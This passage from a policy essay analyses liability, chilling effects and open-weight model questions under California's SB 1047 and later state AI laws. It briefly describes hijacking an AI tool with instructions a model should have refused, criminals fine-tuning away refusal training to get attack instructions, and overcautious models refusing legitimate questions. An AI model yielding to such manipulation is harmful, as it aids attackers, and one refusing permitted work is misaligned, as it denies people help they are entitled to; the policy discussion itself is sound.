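If Wiener was right about existing law, $500,000 of this expected cost existed before the bill, which would add only $10,000 a year. But the bill's other provisions would have made a careless developer easier to sue. If they raised the chance of liability to 1.5 in a thousand, the expected cost would be $765,000. The bill would account for $265,000 of that, with only $15,000 coming from the penalty. The cost the bill adds therefore depends mostly on how much easier it would have made it to win damages. Its supporters reassured companies that it added little to existing law, but it could deter carelessness only if it added something, or at least made companies notice the liability they already faced.

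A developer that is certain its model can't cause a catastrophe will cross out the $510,000. It will still have other costs to consider. The chances and legal fees in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works:

| Event | Cost if it happens | Yearly chance | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model causes a $500 million disaster and the developer is liable | $510 million | 1 in 1,000 | $510,000 |
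| A court wrongly blames the model for such a disaster | $510 million | 1 in 10,000 | $51,000 |
| The state sues and the developer wins | $20 million in legal fees | 1 in 500 | $40,000 |
| The state fines the developer over a smaller harm | $10 million | 1 in 500 | $20,000 |

The sceptical developer's total falls from $621,000 to $111,000 but never reaches zero. The bill let the attorney general recover legal fees but didn't let a developer that won its case do the same, so winning would still have been expensive.

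Hindsight makes a wrongful verdict more likely, because jurors know that the accident happened, and people who know this tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. SB 1047 would have added to the problem by requiring each developer to state every year what critical harms its model might reasonably cause. A company that wrote "none" would look reckless after a disaster, while one that listed a dozen possibilities would have signed a document showing that it knew of the risks. Developers who honestly doubted the risks would have struggled to draft that statement, and their safest response would have been to take more caution than the facts justified, which is itself a burden.

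Insurers may also disagree with the developer about the risk. If an insurer puts the annual chance of a $500 million claim at one in a thousand, it will charge at least $500,000 a year, whatever the developer believes. SB 1047 did not require insurance, so a confident developer could have chosen not to buy it. But lenders and large customers often insist on insurance, and then the developer pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate of *q* rather than its own.

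### A hijacked AI tool as a test of causation

It can be hard to decide whether an AI model caused a loss. Suppose hackers steal $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange after months of preparation. They hold sham job interviews to get close to its staff and later hijack the exchange's internal AI tool, but every step except the hijacking could be done without AI.

Suppose also that SB 1047 had become law and the tool ran on another company's covered model. If it ran on a smaller model, the bill would not have applied.

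The loss is twelve times the $500 million minimum, but to count as a critical harm under the cyberattack clause, it also had to come from an attack on critical infrastructure. That term covers systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state, so a cryptocurrency exchange probably doesn't qualify. The model would also have had to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it.

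The clause on models that act with little human supervision seems more likely to apply, because it covered property loss. But it was limited to conduct that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If thieves trick an employee into opening a door, the employee has usually committed no such crime, and a hijacked tool is in much the same position. The attorney general could still have tried the vague clause on "other grave harms to public safety and security", which Anthropic had wanted to remove, but the developer would have answered that a theft from an exchange, however large, doesn't threaten public safety.

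Even if the theft did count as a critical harm, the state would have had to show that the model materially enabled it. The developer could point out that most of the operation was ordinary deception, but the model might still have been material if the thieves could not have reached the money without the tool. If they hijacked the tool by stealing a password for the software around the model, the model contributed little. The developer would be much more exposed if they fed the model instructions that a better-trained one would have refused. The state would also have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which a successful hijacking does not prove.

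The developer would probably win this case. But with $6 billion at stake, even a 1 percent chance of losing is an expected loss of $60 million, so most companies would hire experienced lawyers. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are fictional could consider such a theft an ordinary crime and still expect large legal bills.

### Complaints that the liability was too weak

Other critics thought developers would pay too rarely. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. He was writing in May about an earlier draft, but his main objection also applies to the final text. Nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a developer can follow every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. The state would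 then struggle to prove a violation, particularly if nobody had thought of a better precaution at the time. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better precautions.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. The activity must be uncommon and must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought that training models with more than 10^26 FLOP was plainly uncommon, and that it was hard to deny the risk of a system that could plausibly do $500 million of damage and that nobody knew how to make safe. Sceptics deny that risk, so a court applying this doctrine would first have to decide whether it is speculative.

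A statute could impose strict liability directly. The no-burden argument would suit a law that did only this better than it suits SB 1047, because the law would require no protocol or audit and a jury would have no reason to second-guess a developer's precautions. If the catastrophes never happened, the developer would owe nothing. It would still have to worry about being wrongly blamed for causing a harm, and more so because it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

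Strict liability also fails for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can expect to lose at most $5 million a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil proposed that courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been reasonably likely, and that the law could require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increased. He would have required insurance only for models that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption, which was still in the bill when he wrote. He also thought it was a mistake to base penalties on training costs, which are easy to measure but may have little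 to do with risk.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained that after the August amendments the bill could be used "only after something really bad happens". He feared that rich companies would accept the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint in Tech Policy Press, saying that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

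This was true of fines, except in cases of imminent danger, but Marcus overlooked the injunctions. He thought the bill had lost the same power that Anthropic worried could lead to overreach. He still supported the bill, hoping that the prospect of liability would make at least one company think harder about what it was doing.

### What the later laws kept

SB 53 dropped most of this. It has no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no penalty based on the cost of training. According to the California Legislature's digest of the law, the attorney general enforces it through a civil penalty. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement about its risks, or not following its own safety framework. According to a California State Assembly committee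 analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

New York made a similar cut. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's agreement with legislators reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million. In Illinois, a developer can also break the law by skipping the outside audit.

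For a $100 million model, SB 53's maximum penalty is 1 percent of the training cost, a tenth of SB 1047's maximum for a first violation. But the state can collect it even if no harm has occurred. It applies to secrecy, dishonesty and broken promises, which are possible whether or not the model is dangerous, so the claim that catastrophes are fictional is irrelevant to it. A developer can avoid the penalty by completing the required paperwork honestly.

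SB 53 therefore resembles the honesty part of Anthropic's July proposal, but it omits the part that made developers share liability for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens in California, the victims will have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the question of duty is unsettled. They will at least be able to show the jury the developer's published safety framework.

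## How a law could deter developers it never penalises

A developer can obey a law, never face a lawsuit and still lose money because of it. The developer may delay a model while its lawyers argue over an unclear clause, or drop a feature that was probably legal. These losses are the chilling effect, *U* in the cost formula. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted that SB 1047 would have a "downstream chilling effect" on AI investment and small businesses, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

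Opponents applied the idea to several different predictions. They expected developers to take more care than the law required, a new regulator to look for more to regulate, companies to leave California or withhold products from it, and founders to abandon projects the bill didn't cover.

### Vague standards and excessive care

Critics told Goldman that the bill's language was too vague and that developers feared liability for whatever customers did with their models. Dean Ball gave an example in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after the August amendments. The bill's critical harms included a cyberattack for which a model provided "precise instructions". Ball wrote that users could trick nearly any model of the time into giving such instructions, depending on how a court interpreted "precise".

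A developer that doesn't know how much risk a court will allow can protect itself by staying well below the likely limit. The usual starting point for the economics of this is Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics. In their model, a company chooses how much risk to take, *x*. The expected harm to others is *L(x)*, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court will find the risk excessive and make the company pay for the harm. The company therefore expects to pay *F(x) × L(x)*.

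Taking slightly less risk saves the company money in two ways. It reduces the harm that the company might have to pay for, but the company may escape liability anyway, so this saving is too small to make it careful enough. It also reduces the chance of having to pay at all. That second saving benefits only the company, since the victims bear the loss if the company doesn't, and it encourages too much care. At the level of risk that is best for society, the second effect is stronger if

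*F′(x) × L(x) > (1 − F(x)) × L′(x)*

where *F′* and *L′* are the rates at which *F* and *L* rise as the company takes more risk.

Suppose a developer can choose between three levels of precaution against a $500 million disaster. With basic precautions the chance of the disaster is 3 percent, with sound ones 1 percent and with extreme ones 0.8 percent. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Cost to society | Chance that a court finds them inadequate | Developer's expected cost |
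|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | $15 million | $15 million | 95% | $14.25 million |
| Sound | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million | 50% | $6.5 million |
| Extreme | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | 5% | $6.2 million |

Sound precautions are best for society. If the developer knew that a court would accept them, it would spend $4 million and stop there. Because it doesn't know, it chooses extreme precautions and spends another $2 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm.

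Vagueness can also have the opposite effect. If the chances of an adverse finding were 30, 20 and 10 percent, the developer's expected costs would be $4.5 million, $5 million and $6.4 million, and it would choose basic precautions. Calfee and Craswell concluded that uncertainty may lead to too much care or too little, even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Too little care is most likely when proper precautions would leave hardly any expected harm. Companies that dislike risk are more likely to take too much.

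The model partly supports the no-burden argument. If the disaster is impossible, the expected harm is zero in every row, and the developer chooses basic precautions however vague the law is. That choice can change if the state can fine a developer for inadequate precautions when nobody has been hurt. With a $10 million fine and the chances in the table, the expected costs are $9.5 million, $9 million and $6.5 million (assuming that the state always brings a case). The developer would then spend $6 million on precautions even though its AI model was harmless. SB 1047 allowed fines of this kind until the August amendments. For a developer that was sure its AI model was harmless, the amendments removed much of the reason for excessive care, though court orders remained possible.

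Besides overspending on safety, a nervous developer can make its model refuse too many requests, so that a virologist with a legitimate question gets no answer. Ball complained that some precautions make models perform worse and that the bill did not address this trade-off.

Later work suggests that uncertainty may harm companies more than it changes their behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a rational company might respond to greater uncertainty by taking slightly more or slightly less care, but that this would help it less than the greater chance of trouble with the regulator would harm it. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they say that uncertainty harms companies when the authorities are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. This helps explain why big companies lobby for clear rules, and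 will even accept less favourable ones to get them. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, argues that companies tend to comply more when the law is clearer, the reverse of what SB 1047's critics feared.

Economic theory therefore doesn't establish that a vague AI law would make developers too cautious. The final bill was also less vague than the critics' language implied. It used the standard of reasonable care, which has centuries of precedent, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out. But no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, so the first developers to face a lawsuit would have had little to guide them. Ball had understood Anthropic's proposal to make a developer's liability depend largely on the quality of its safety plan. That would have given developers a clearer target than the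 final bill, under which the plan was one factor among several.

### A regulator with too little to do

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball imagined working at the division if the catastrophes never came. In his scenario, an employee with nothing to police would want to prove the office's value and would find something else to do.

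In Ball's example, parents begin to homeschool their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The Division has no authority over education, but it oversees the models. An employee rereads the safety certifications, decides that some are inadequate, and starts an investigation that may end in a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give the Division more staff and wider powers. Ball expected such clashes over 10 to 20 years, and thought they would eventually block or hinder many useful applications of AI. A company that foresaw such a clash might avoid any product that threatened a well-connected profession.

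This objection is awkward for the no-burden argument because it gets stronger if the risks are fictional. An office that deals with real catastrophes has less time for homeschooling software. (Ball thought the Division might be idle in either case, since the FBI would take over after a serious attack.)

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a similar warning, according to Mowshowitz. In *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, the Foundation for American Innovation called startups' worries about mission creep "quite valid". The Foundation was criticising the early draft's test of how well a model was likely to perform, which the final bill dropped.

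Ball's readers added arguments on both sides. One compared the bill to California's environmental review law, which opponents of a project had used to argue that noisy students were a form of pollution. Another shared Ball's concerns but feared that, without modest regulation now, politicians would pass something much worse after the first scandal. In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, a reader expected the technology industry to lobby just as hard as the teachers. The reply was that this would be "textbook regulatory capture", because AI companies would be paying the Division's staff. A regulator captured by AI companies would be a problem for public safety, but it would probably not frighten those companies.

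The August amendments abolished the Division and gave oversight and enforcement to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Mowshowitz thought this made the objection moot. Ball disagreed, writing that the Division survived "in all but name" as the Board of Frontier Models, whose guidance would probably become a set of de facto rules. He had a point about the guidance, because developers had to consider it, though they did not have to follow it, and one that ignored it would have struggled to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

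The Board would still have been much weaker than the body in Ball's essay, because it would not have received certifications or had the power to sue. Ball had also worried that the Division could lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models until the rules covered ordinary products in education or law. The final bill prevented that by covering only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. The attorney general, unlike the Division, already had plenty of other work, though an elected official might still welcome a fight with a technology company. Of the laws states have since enacted, New York's is the best test of Ball's prediction, because it created a dedicated office.

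### Leaving California or withholding products

In a letter of 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Zoe Lofgren warned that companies would leave California or withhold models. She based this warning on Meta's recent decision to withhold multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe. She blamed that decision on Europe's "precautionary rules".

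Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) repeated her warning in a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He did not say that OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would move or withhold anything. Kwon offered no evidence that companies would leave, so both letters rely on Lofgren's single example. His main argument was that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. A federal law with the same duties would remove any reason to move to Texas, but it would not make complying with them cheaper.

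Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* gave two reasons to doubt that companies would leave. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it. People had also made similar predictions about other Californian laws, including the state's data privacy law, yet California remained the centre of the technology industry. The Nation (2024) also argued that the bill's reach made an exodus unlikely, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower, who predicted that the "stifling of AI progress" would "fail to materialize".

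The first reason is convincing about relocation. But a company that can't escape a law by moving can avoid it only by no longer selling in the state, which is closer to what Meta did in Europe. Wiener's letter did not discuss Meta. His second reason is weaker, because California could remain the centre of the industry even if the privacy law had driven some companies away or stopped others from starting. He gave no figures that would settle this.

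Meta's decision is also an imperfect guide to what SB 1047 would have done, because the company's dispute with European regulators that summer was largely about using people's posts to train AI, which is a data protection issue. But it does show that a large company will withhold a model from a rich market of several hundred million people when it dislikes the rules there.

Withholding a model from California would be expensive for a company that sells access to it. The state produces about 14 percent of American economic output. If a developer earns $1 billion a year from American customers, after the cost of serving them, and California's share matches its share of output, withdrawing would cost $140 million a year, compared with under $1 million for compliance. Withdrawal would make sense only if the developer expected at least about $139 million a year in liability, equivalent to a 27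 percent yearly chance of a $510 million judgment. A delay is more plausible, because holding a model back from California for a month would cost about $12 million, which a cautious legal department might think worthwhile. A company that gives its models away, as Meta did, would lose less by withdrawing because it has few direct sales.

### Acting on false beliefs about the bill

People can also respond to a law that exists only in their heads. Brookings identified four claims about SB 1047 that it considered significant misrepresentations:

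- **Proof of safety.** Opponents said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The text at the time asked only for "reasonable assurance".
- **Prison for mistakes.** Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury in California requires a person to state something that they know is false.
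- **The kill switch.** The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies they don't control.
- **Small developers.** Li, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, described burdens on small or new developers whom the thresholds excluded.

Brookings conceded that the kill switch claim was not clearly false. One clause of the June text limited the requirement to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but another applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. Wiener corrected this in August, in amendments that also replaced the penalty of perjury for lying to the government with ordinary civil liability. Brookings thought misrepresentation had probably helped bring about the change to a reasonable care standard, which made the law clearer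 but probably less rigorous.

Supporters made mistakes too. Goldman reported in July 2024 that Wiener had assured investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill's text at the time allowed fines even if no harm had occurred. Brookings wrote that under the final bill the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. In fact, the attorney general could seek court orders without meeting that condition.

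Mowshowitz mentioned someone else's informal survey, in which only about 25 percent of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold. Only a new law could have lowered it. He did not say how many people took part or who they were, so the figure is weak evidence about founders or investors in general. The other 75 percent may have been unsure rather than wrong. Some doubt was understandable, since the first versions of the bill had no dollar threshold.

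Such beliefs could be expensive. If 1,000 startups each paid a lawyer $5,000 to confirm that the bill didn't apply to them, they would spend $5 million, more than the high estimate of $4.6 million for five covered developers' first-year compliance costs. Mowshowitz dismissed the idea that startups would leave California because of what the bill did, and offered to bet against it, but he allowed that some might leave because they misunderstood the bill or "in some sort of huff".

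Whether this kind of cost counts against a bill depends partly on why someone is asking. A legislator trying to predict the bill's effects if it passes should include it, because a misunderstanding can still lead a startup to move to Texas. The legislator should also expect the cost to shrink quickly, since a lawyer or a one-page notice from the state can correct a simple error about who has to comply. Part of the cost comes from the campaign against the bill, so startups will bear that part even if the bill fails.

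It would be perverse, though, to let opponents defeat a bill by pointing to fears they spread themselves. Any bill would then count as too burdensome if its opponents misrepresented it badly enough. A reasonable compromise is to hold drafters responsible for misreadings their wording invites, such as the one about the kill switch, and to hold people who ignore a plain $100 million threshold responsible for the rest. This helps assign blame, but the no-burden argument still fails if *U* is above zero, no matter who caused it.

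### What happened under SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and developers have kept releasing frontier models. Singer and colleagues wrote in November of "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year since the law passed. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the legislators behind the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called for AI companies to slow down. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* sets out their proposal for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research caught up. They probably would not have needed to propose this if their own laws had already frightened developers into slowing down.

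This is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, at least for a law like SB 53, but weaker evidence about smaller effects. Companies announce the models they release, but they seldom announce features they dropped on their lawyers' advice, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a model came out a month later than planned.

The effects of a privacy law are easier to measure because it covers thousands of companies. Researchers can compare investment or product launches before and after the law with the same figures for a place without such a law. That comparison is hard to make for SB 53 because the same few developers supply every state. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* draws on history to argue that SB 1047 had design flaws that recur in early attempts to regulate transformative technologies, but historical parallels can't show how many products a particular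 law would have deterred.

SB 53 also leaves out much of what developers feared in SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill and dropped its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. If developers had withdrawn models from California over SB 53, they would very probably have done so over SB 1047 too. But they kept releasing models, which shows that they can tolerate disclosure rules. It doesn't show how they would have reacted to the threat of a $10 million fine or a court order.

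SB 53 regulates frontier developers in California, as SB 1047 would have, so it is a fair test of the claim that any such law would drive them out. It doesn't show much about the effects of a vague standard of care, because it largely lets developers write their own standards. Singer and colleagues describe it as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and then lets the government check their claims.

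That arrangement may have a different chilling effect, because a developer that can be penalised for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to promise less. A company that would have pledged to delay any model that failed a certain test may instead pledge to "consider appropriate measures", which is hard to violate. Wiener's answer, given to Route Fifty in *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), is that everyone can read the frameworks and say which companies have "cruddy protocols". By February, according to the same article, there were already reports of denials that anyone had broken the law. Public criticism should discourage weak promises, but accusations of broken promises give a cautious company another reason to promise less.

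## Open-weight models and the businesses built on them

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, see what they do with them or stop anyone from training away the safeguards.

Open release is the hardest case for the no-burden argument. If fear of liability leads a developer to keep its weights closed, most of the loss falls on startups and researchers whom SB 1047 would not have covered. That loss is part of *E*, the cost to third parties, so no developer's compliance budget includes it.

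A developer has less at stake in releasing a model's weights than the businesses that build on it. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs and having suppliers standardise on them, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Gains like these are real but indirect. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $5 million a year to its developer and $100 million a year to the firms that build on it. A legal risk that the developer values at $6 million a year would then be enough for it to keep the weights closed. If the danger were imaginary, the other firms would lose $100 million a year and no catastrophe would be prevented.

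### The critics' chain

The critics' argument had four steps:

1. The developer of a covered model answers for derivative models, which other people make by modifying it.
2. The developer can't control or predict what those people do.
3. Its lawyers therefore advise it to keep the weights closed.
4. Startups and researchers who can't afford to train a large model lose the one they build on.

In his Understanding AI article, Timothy B. Lee applied the argument to Meta. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, less than half of SB 1047's threshold, but Lee thought the next generation could easily pass it. Meta trained its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who downloaded a model could fine-tune the refusals away. If Meta had to vouch for those altered versions too, Lee wrote, its only way to comply might be to withhold the weights.

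Meta made the same argument. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman also argued that liability for things developers couldn't prevent would discourage them from keeping their technology open, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta's warning deserves some weight because its decision about whether to keep its models open mattered most. But Meta was also lobbying against the bill, and warning that it might close its models helped its case.

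Andrew Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that there was "no known defense" against people who fine-tune an open model to remove its safety training. He compared the bill to a law that would make electric motor manufacturers liable if someone put one of their motors in a guided bomb. He argued that motor makers would close, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. In a second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he added that many open-source contributors had no revenue to pay lawyers and auditors.

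Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI developers, told Wiener that startups relied on open models because they were cheaper and easier to get than closed ones. In a commentary for Fortune, Fei-Fei Li (2024) asked how universities would train computer science students without access to suitable models. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, was one of the founders who campaigned against the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). He doubted that anyone could prove that his view of a general-purpose technology's future risks would match a judge and jury's ten years later.

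The second step of the argument is sound, but the critics overstated the first. In Ng's analogy, a motor maker is liable whenever someone misuses a motor, and Li wrote that the bill held the original developer liable "in the event of misuse". But even the drafts they were criticising set a standard for the developer's own conduct. The fourth step needs a qualification. Startups would have kept every model they already had, because nobody can recall published weights. If a developer withheld a new model, they stood to lose the difference between that model and the best one still available. This difference would be small at first and grow as the older models fell behind.

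In April 2024, the AI lab Answer.AI published *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, which argued that only big businesses could bear the liability for general-purpose tools. This matters less than it might seem, because companies that can spend $100 million on one training run are usually big businesses.

### What the amendments changed

By early June 2024, Wiener had promised two changes for open models. Developers would not need the ability to shut down models they had released, and they would not be responsible for models that someone else had substantially fine-tuned.

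The shutdown rule had been the easiest part of the bill to attack, and AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made the same objection to it as Li. In the final text, which AGORA archived, the duty covered only training and the copies "controlled by a developer". This gave an advantage to startups that had downloaded a model's weights, because they could have kept working during a shutdown, when startups that rented access to a closed model could have lost it overnight.

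The fine-tuning rule helped open developers less. Responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, provided that the work also reached the compute threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener presented the $10 million figure as a response to the open-source community. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that anyone who spent less was not a "developer" and had no duties under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the original developer remained responsible for smaller modifications, so the rule that kept startups out of the bill also left the first step of the critics' argument intact.

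Some unconditional duties were also harder to meet for an open model, even a harmless one. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative model's actions back to that model, which is difficult when strangers can modify it. The bill required this only as far as "reasonably possible". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, acknowledged the amendments in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* but still expected compliance to be "a significant burden" for companies that release their code.

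### A $1 million fine-tune and a $12 million one

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that cost just over $100 million to train. Criminals use a fine-tuned version to black out a region, causing $800 million in damage. The model gave them precise instructions, so the attack counts as a critical harm. Who is responsible under SB 1047 depends largely on how much the fine-tuning cost.

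In the first case, a security startup spent $1 million training the model on examples of real attacks, and the model stopped refusing to help with them. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $1 million buys about 7×10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the original run. The startup is not a developer, so it has no protocol to write and no audit to pay for, though victims could still sue it for ordinary negligence. The attorney general's case under the bill would be against the company that published the weights, and would have to show that:

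- the company failed to take reasonable care over what modified copies of its model could do;
- its release of the model caused or materially enabled the blackout;
- an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the same instructions elsewhere.

The company's best defence would be a record showing that it fine-tuned the model in the same way before release and found that the modified model added little to what was already public. If it had tested only the version that refused harmful requests, its defence would be weak, because people in the field knew how cheaply refusals could be removed. It could face a penalty of about $10 million and damages of up to $800 million.

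The company might also argue that, read literally, the bill doesn't treat a $1 million fine-tune as a covered model or a derivative of one. The final text passed by the California Legislature lists the kinds of "covered model derivative", and the only fine-tuned copies on the list are those that cost more than $10 million but stayed within the compute threshold. This looks like a drafting mistake, since under both the section-by-section summary and Mowshowitz's reading, the original developer is responsible for small fine-tunes. The defence probably wouldn't have helped the company much, because the state could have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack, or that the fine-tuned copy was a derivative because the startup had combined it with other software, which the list covers separately.

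In the second case, the startup spent $12 million and passed the compute threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP. It has therefore created a new covered model and become its developer, with all the duties that involves, and the attorney general would sue the startup. The maximum first penalty is 10 percent of the training compute's cost. That is $1.2 million if only the fine-tuning counts and about $11.2 million if the original run counts too, and the text is unclear about which applies.

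The original company is in a much better position here, though it still faces some legal risk. Its own protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that enabled a critical harm, and the company would still be subject to ordinary negligence law.

On the high estimate, the transfer would cost the startup $921,500 in its first year of compliance. That is 7.7 percent of what it spent on fine-tuning, compared with 0.9 percent of a $100 million training run. Supporters' assurance that the bill left startups alone does not hold for companies of this size.

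Few startups would have taken over responsibility for an open model at first. At $2 per chip-hour, $12 million buys only 8.6×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute threshold, and the price would have to fall to about 58 cents before $12 million was enough. At 2024 prices, a startup would have had to spend about $42 million before it took over responsibility, so open developers got much less relief from the amendment than one would expect from the $10 million figure.

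### Mowshowitz's reply and the problem of testing

Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might lead a company to keep some weights closed, and wrote that if it hampered open models more than closed ones, that would be "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

He supported this by considering a case in which Meta can do nothing to stop people from using one of its models to cause a catastrophe. If they could have caused it anyway by other means, Meta is not liable, because its model did not materially enable the harm. Otherwise, Meta is about to give them the means they lacked, and it should solve that problem before it releases anything. He added that negligence law already required this, so a business plan that the bill made impossible was probably already unlawful.

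This was supporters' best answer, and it refutes the claim that the bill banned open models. It also restates the no-burden argument more carefully, because it implies that the bill would not burden developers of harmless open models. That is true only if developers and courts can tell which models are harmless.

Sherman told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for. Testing is also harder for an open model. The developer of a closed model can test what it sells and correct mistakes later, but the developer of an open model has only one attempt to anticipate everything other people might do to the model, including with techniques nobody has invented yet.

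Even a fairly good test would lead developers to withhold many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. In an invented example, 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the withheld models are safe. If the catastrophic risks are imaginary, every withheld model is safe. The same pattern holds for any test that sometimes raises a false alarm. "To the extent that they are dangerous" should therefore read "to the extent that they seem dangerous", and someone who thinks the risks are imaginary will expect apparent danger to differ greatly from actual danger.

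A second difficulty is that a model can be dangerous and still worth releasing. Lee pointed out that people can turn trucks into bombs, but nobody would ban trucks for that reason. A model that helps criminals attack networks may help defenders even more, and he wasn't sure the bill let a developer count those benefits. Mowshowitz thought it did, since reasonable care means weighing harms against benefits. By August the bill required reasonable care instead of the "reasonable assurance" Lee had written about, so Mowshowitz had the better case. Even so, a jury that has just heard about an $800 million blackout may give a developer little credit for attacks the model helped prevent.

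Ryan Greenblatt, who supported the bill, analyzed the version that still had the limited duty exemption. He rejected the claim that it banned open release of models above 10^26 FLOP, since a developer could publish any model that qualified for an exemption. But he granted that it effectively barred developers from openly releasing a model with hazardous capabilities until the world was robust enough to cope with them. He considered that trade reasonable because an open release can't be reversed, though he didn't think the case was clear-cut.

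He also thought the bill set the threshold for a hazardous capability somewhat too low. He would have preferred one closer to helping a small team kill a million people than to causing $500 million in damage, and he thought effectively banning open models would probably be a mistake if they posed no substantial risk. So even on a supporter's account, the bill could have kept some models closed when the danger didn't justify it. The legislature then removed the exemption, which would have given open developers their clearest assurance that a model was safe to publish.

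Some open releases may not be worth their risk. Academics who supported the bill, many of whom used open models every day, wrote in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that their work poses more risks than benefits, and that the same might be true of some future AI models. If they were right about even one model, withholding it could be very valuable. But anyone who argues that this benefit justifies accepting *E* is no longer claiming that *E* is zero.

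### Meta's Muse models

Meta closed its leading model even though SB 1047 never became law. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its open-source strategy. By then, developers had built thousands of applications on the Llama models, according to The Next Web (2026). Muse Spark was mainly a tool for Meta's own apps, and outsiders could use it only through a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called that even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

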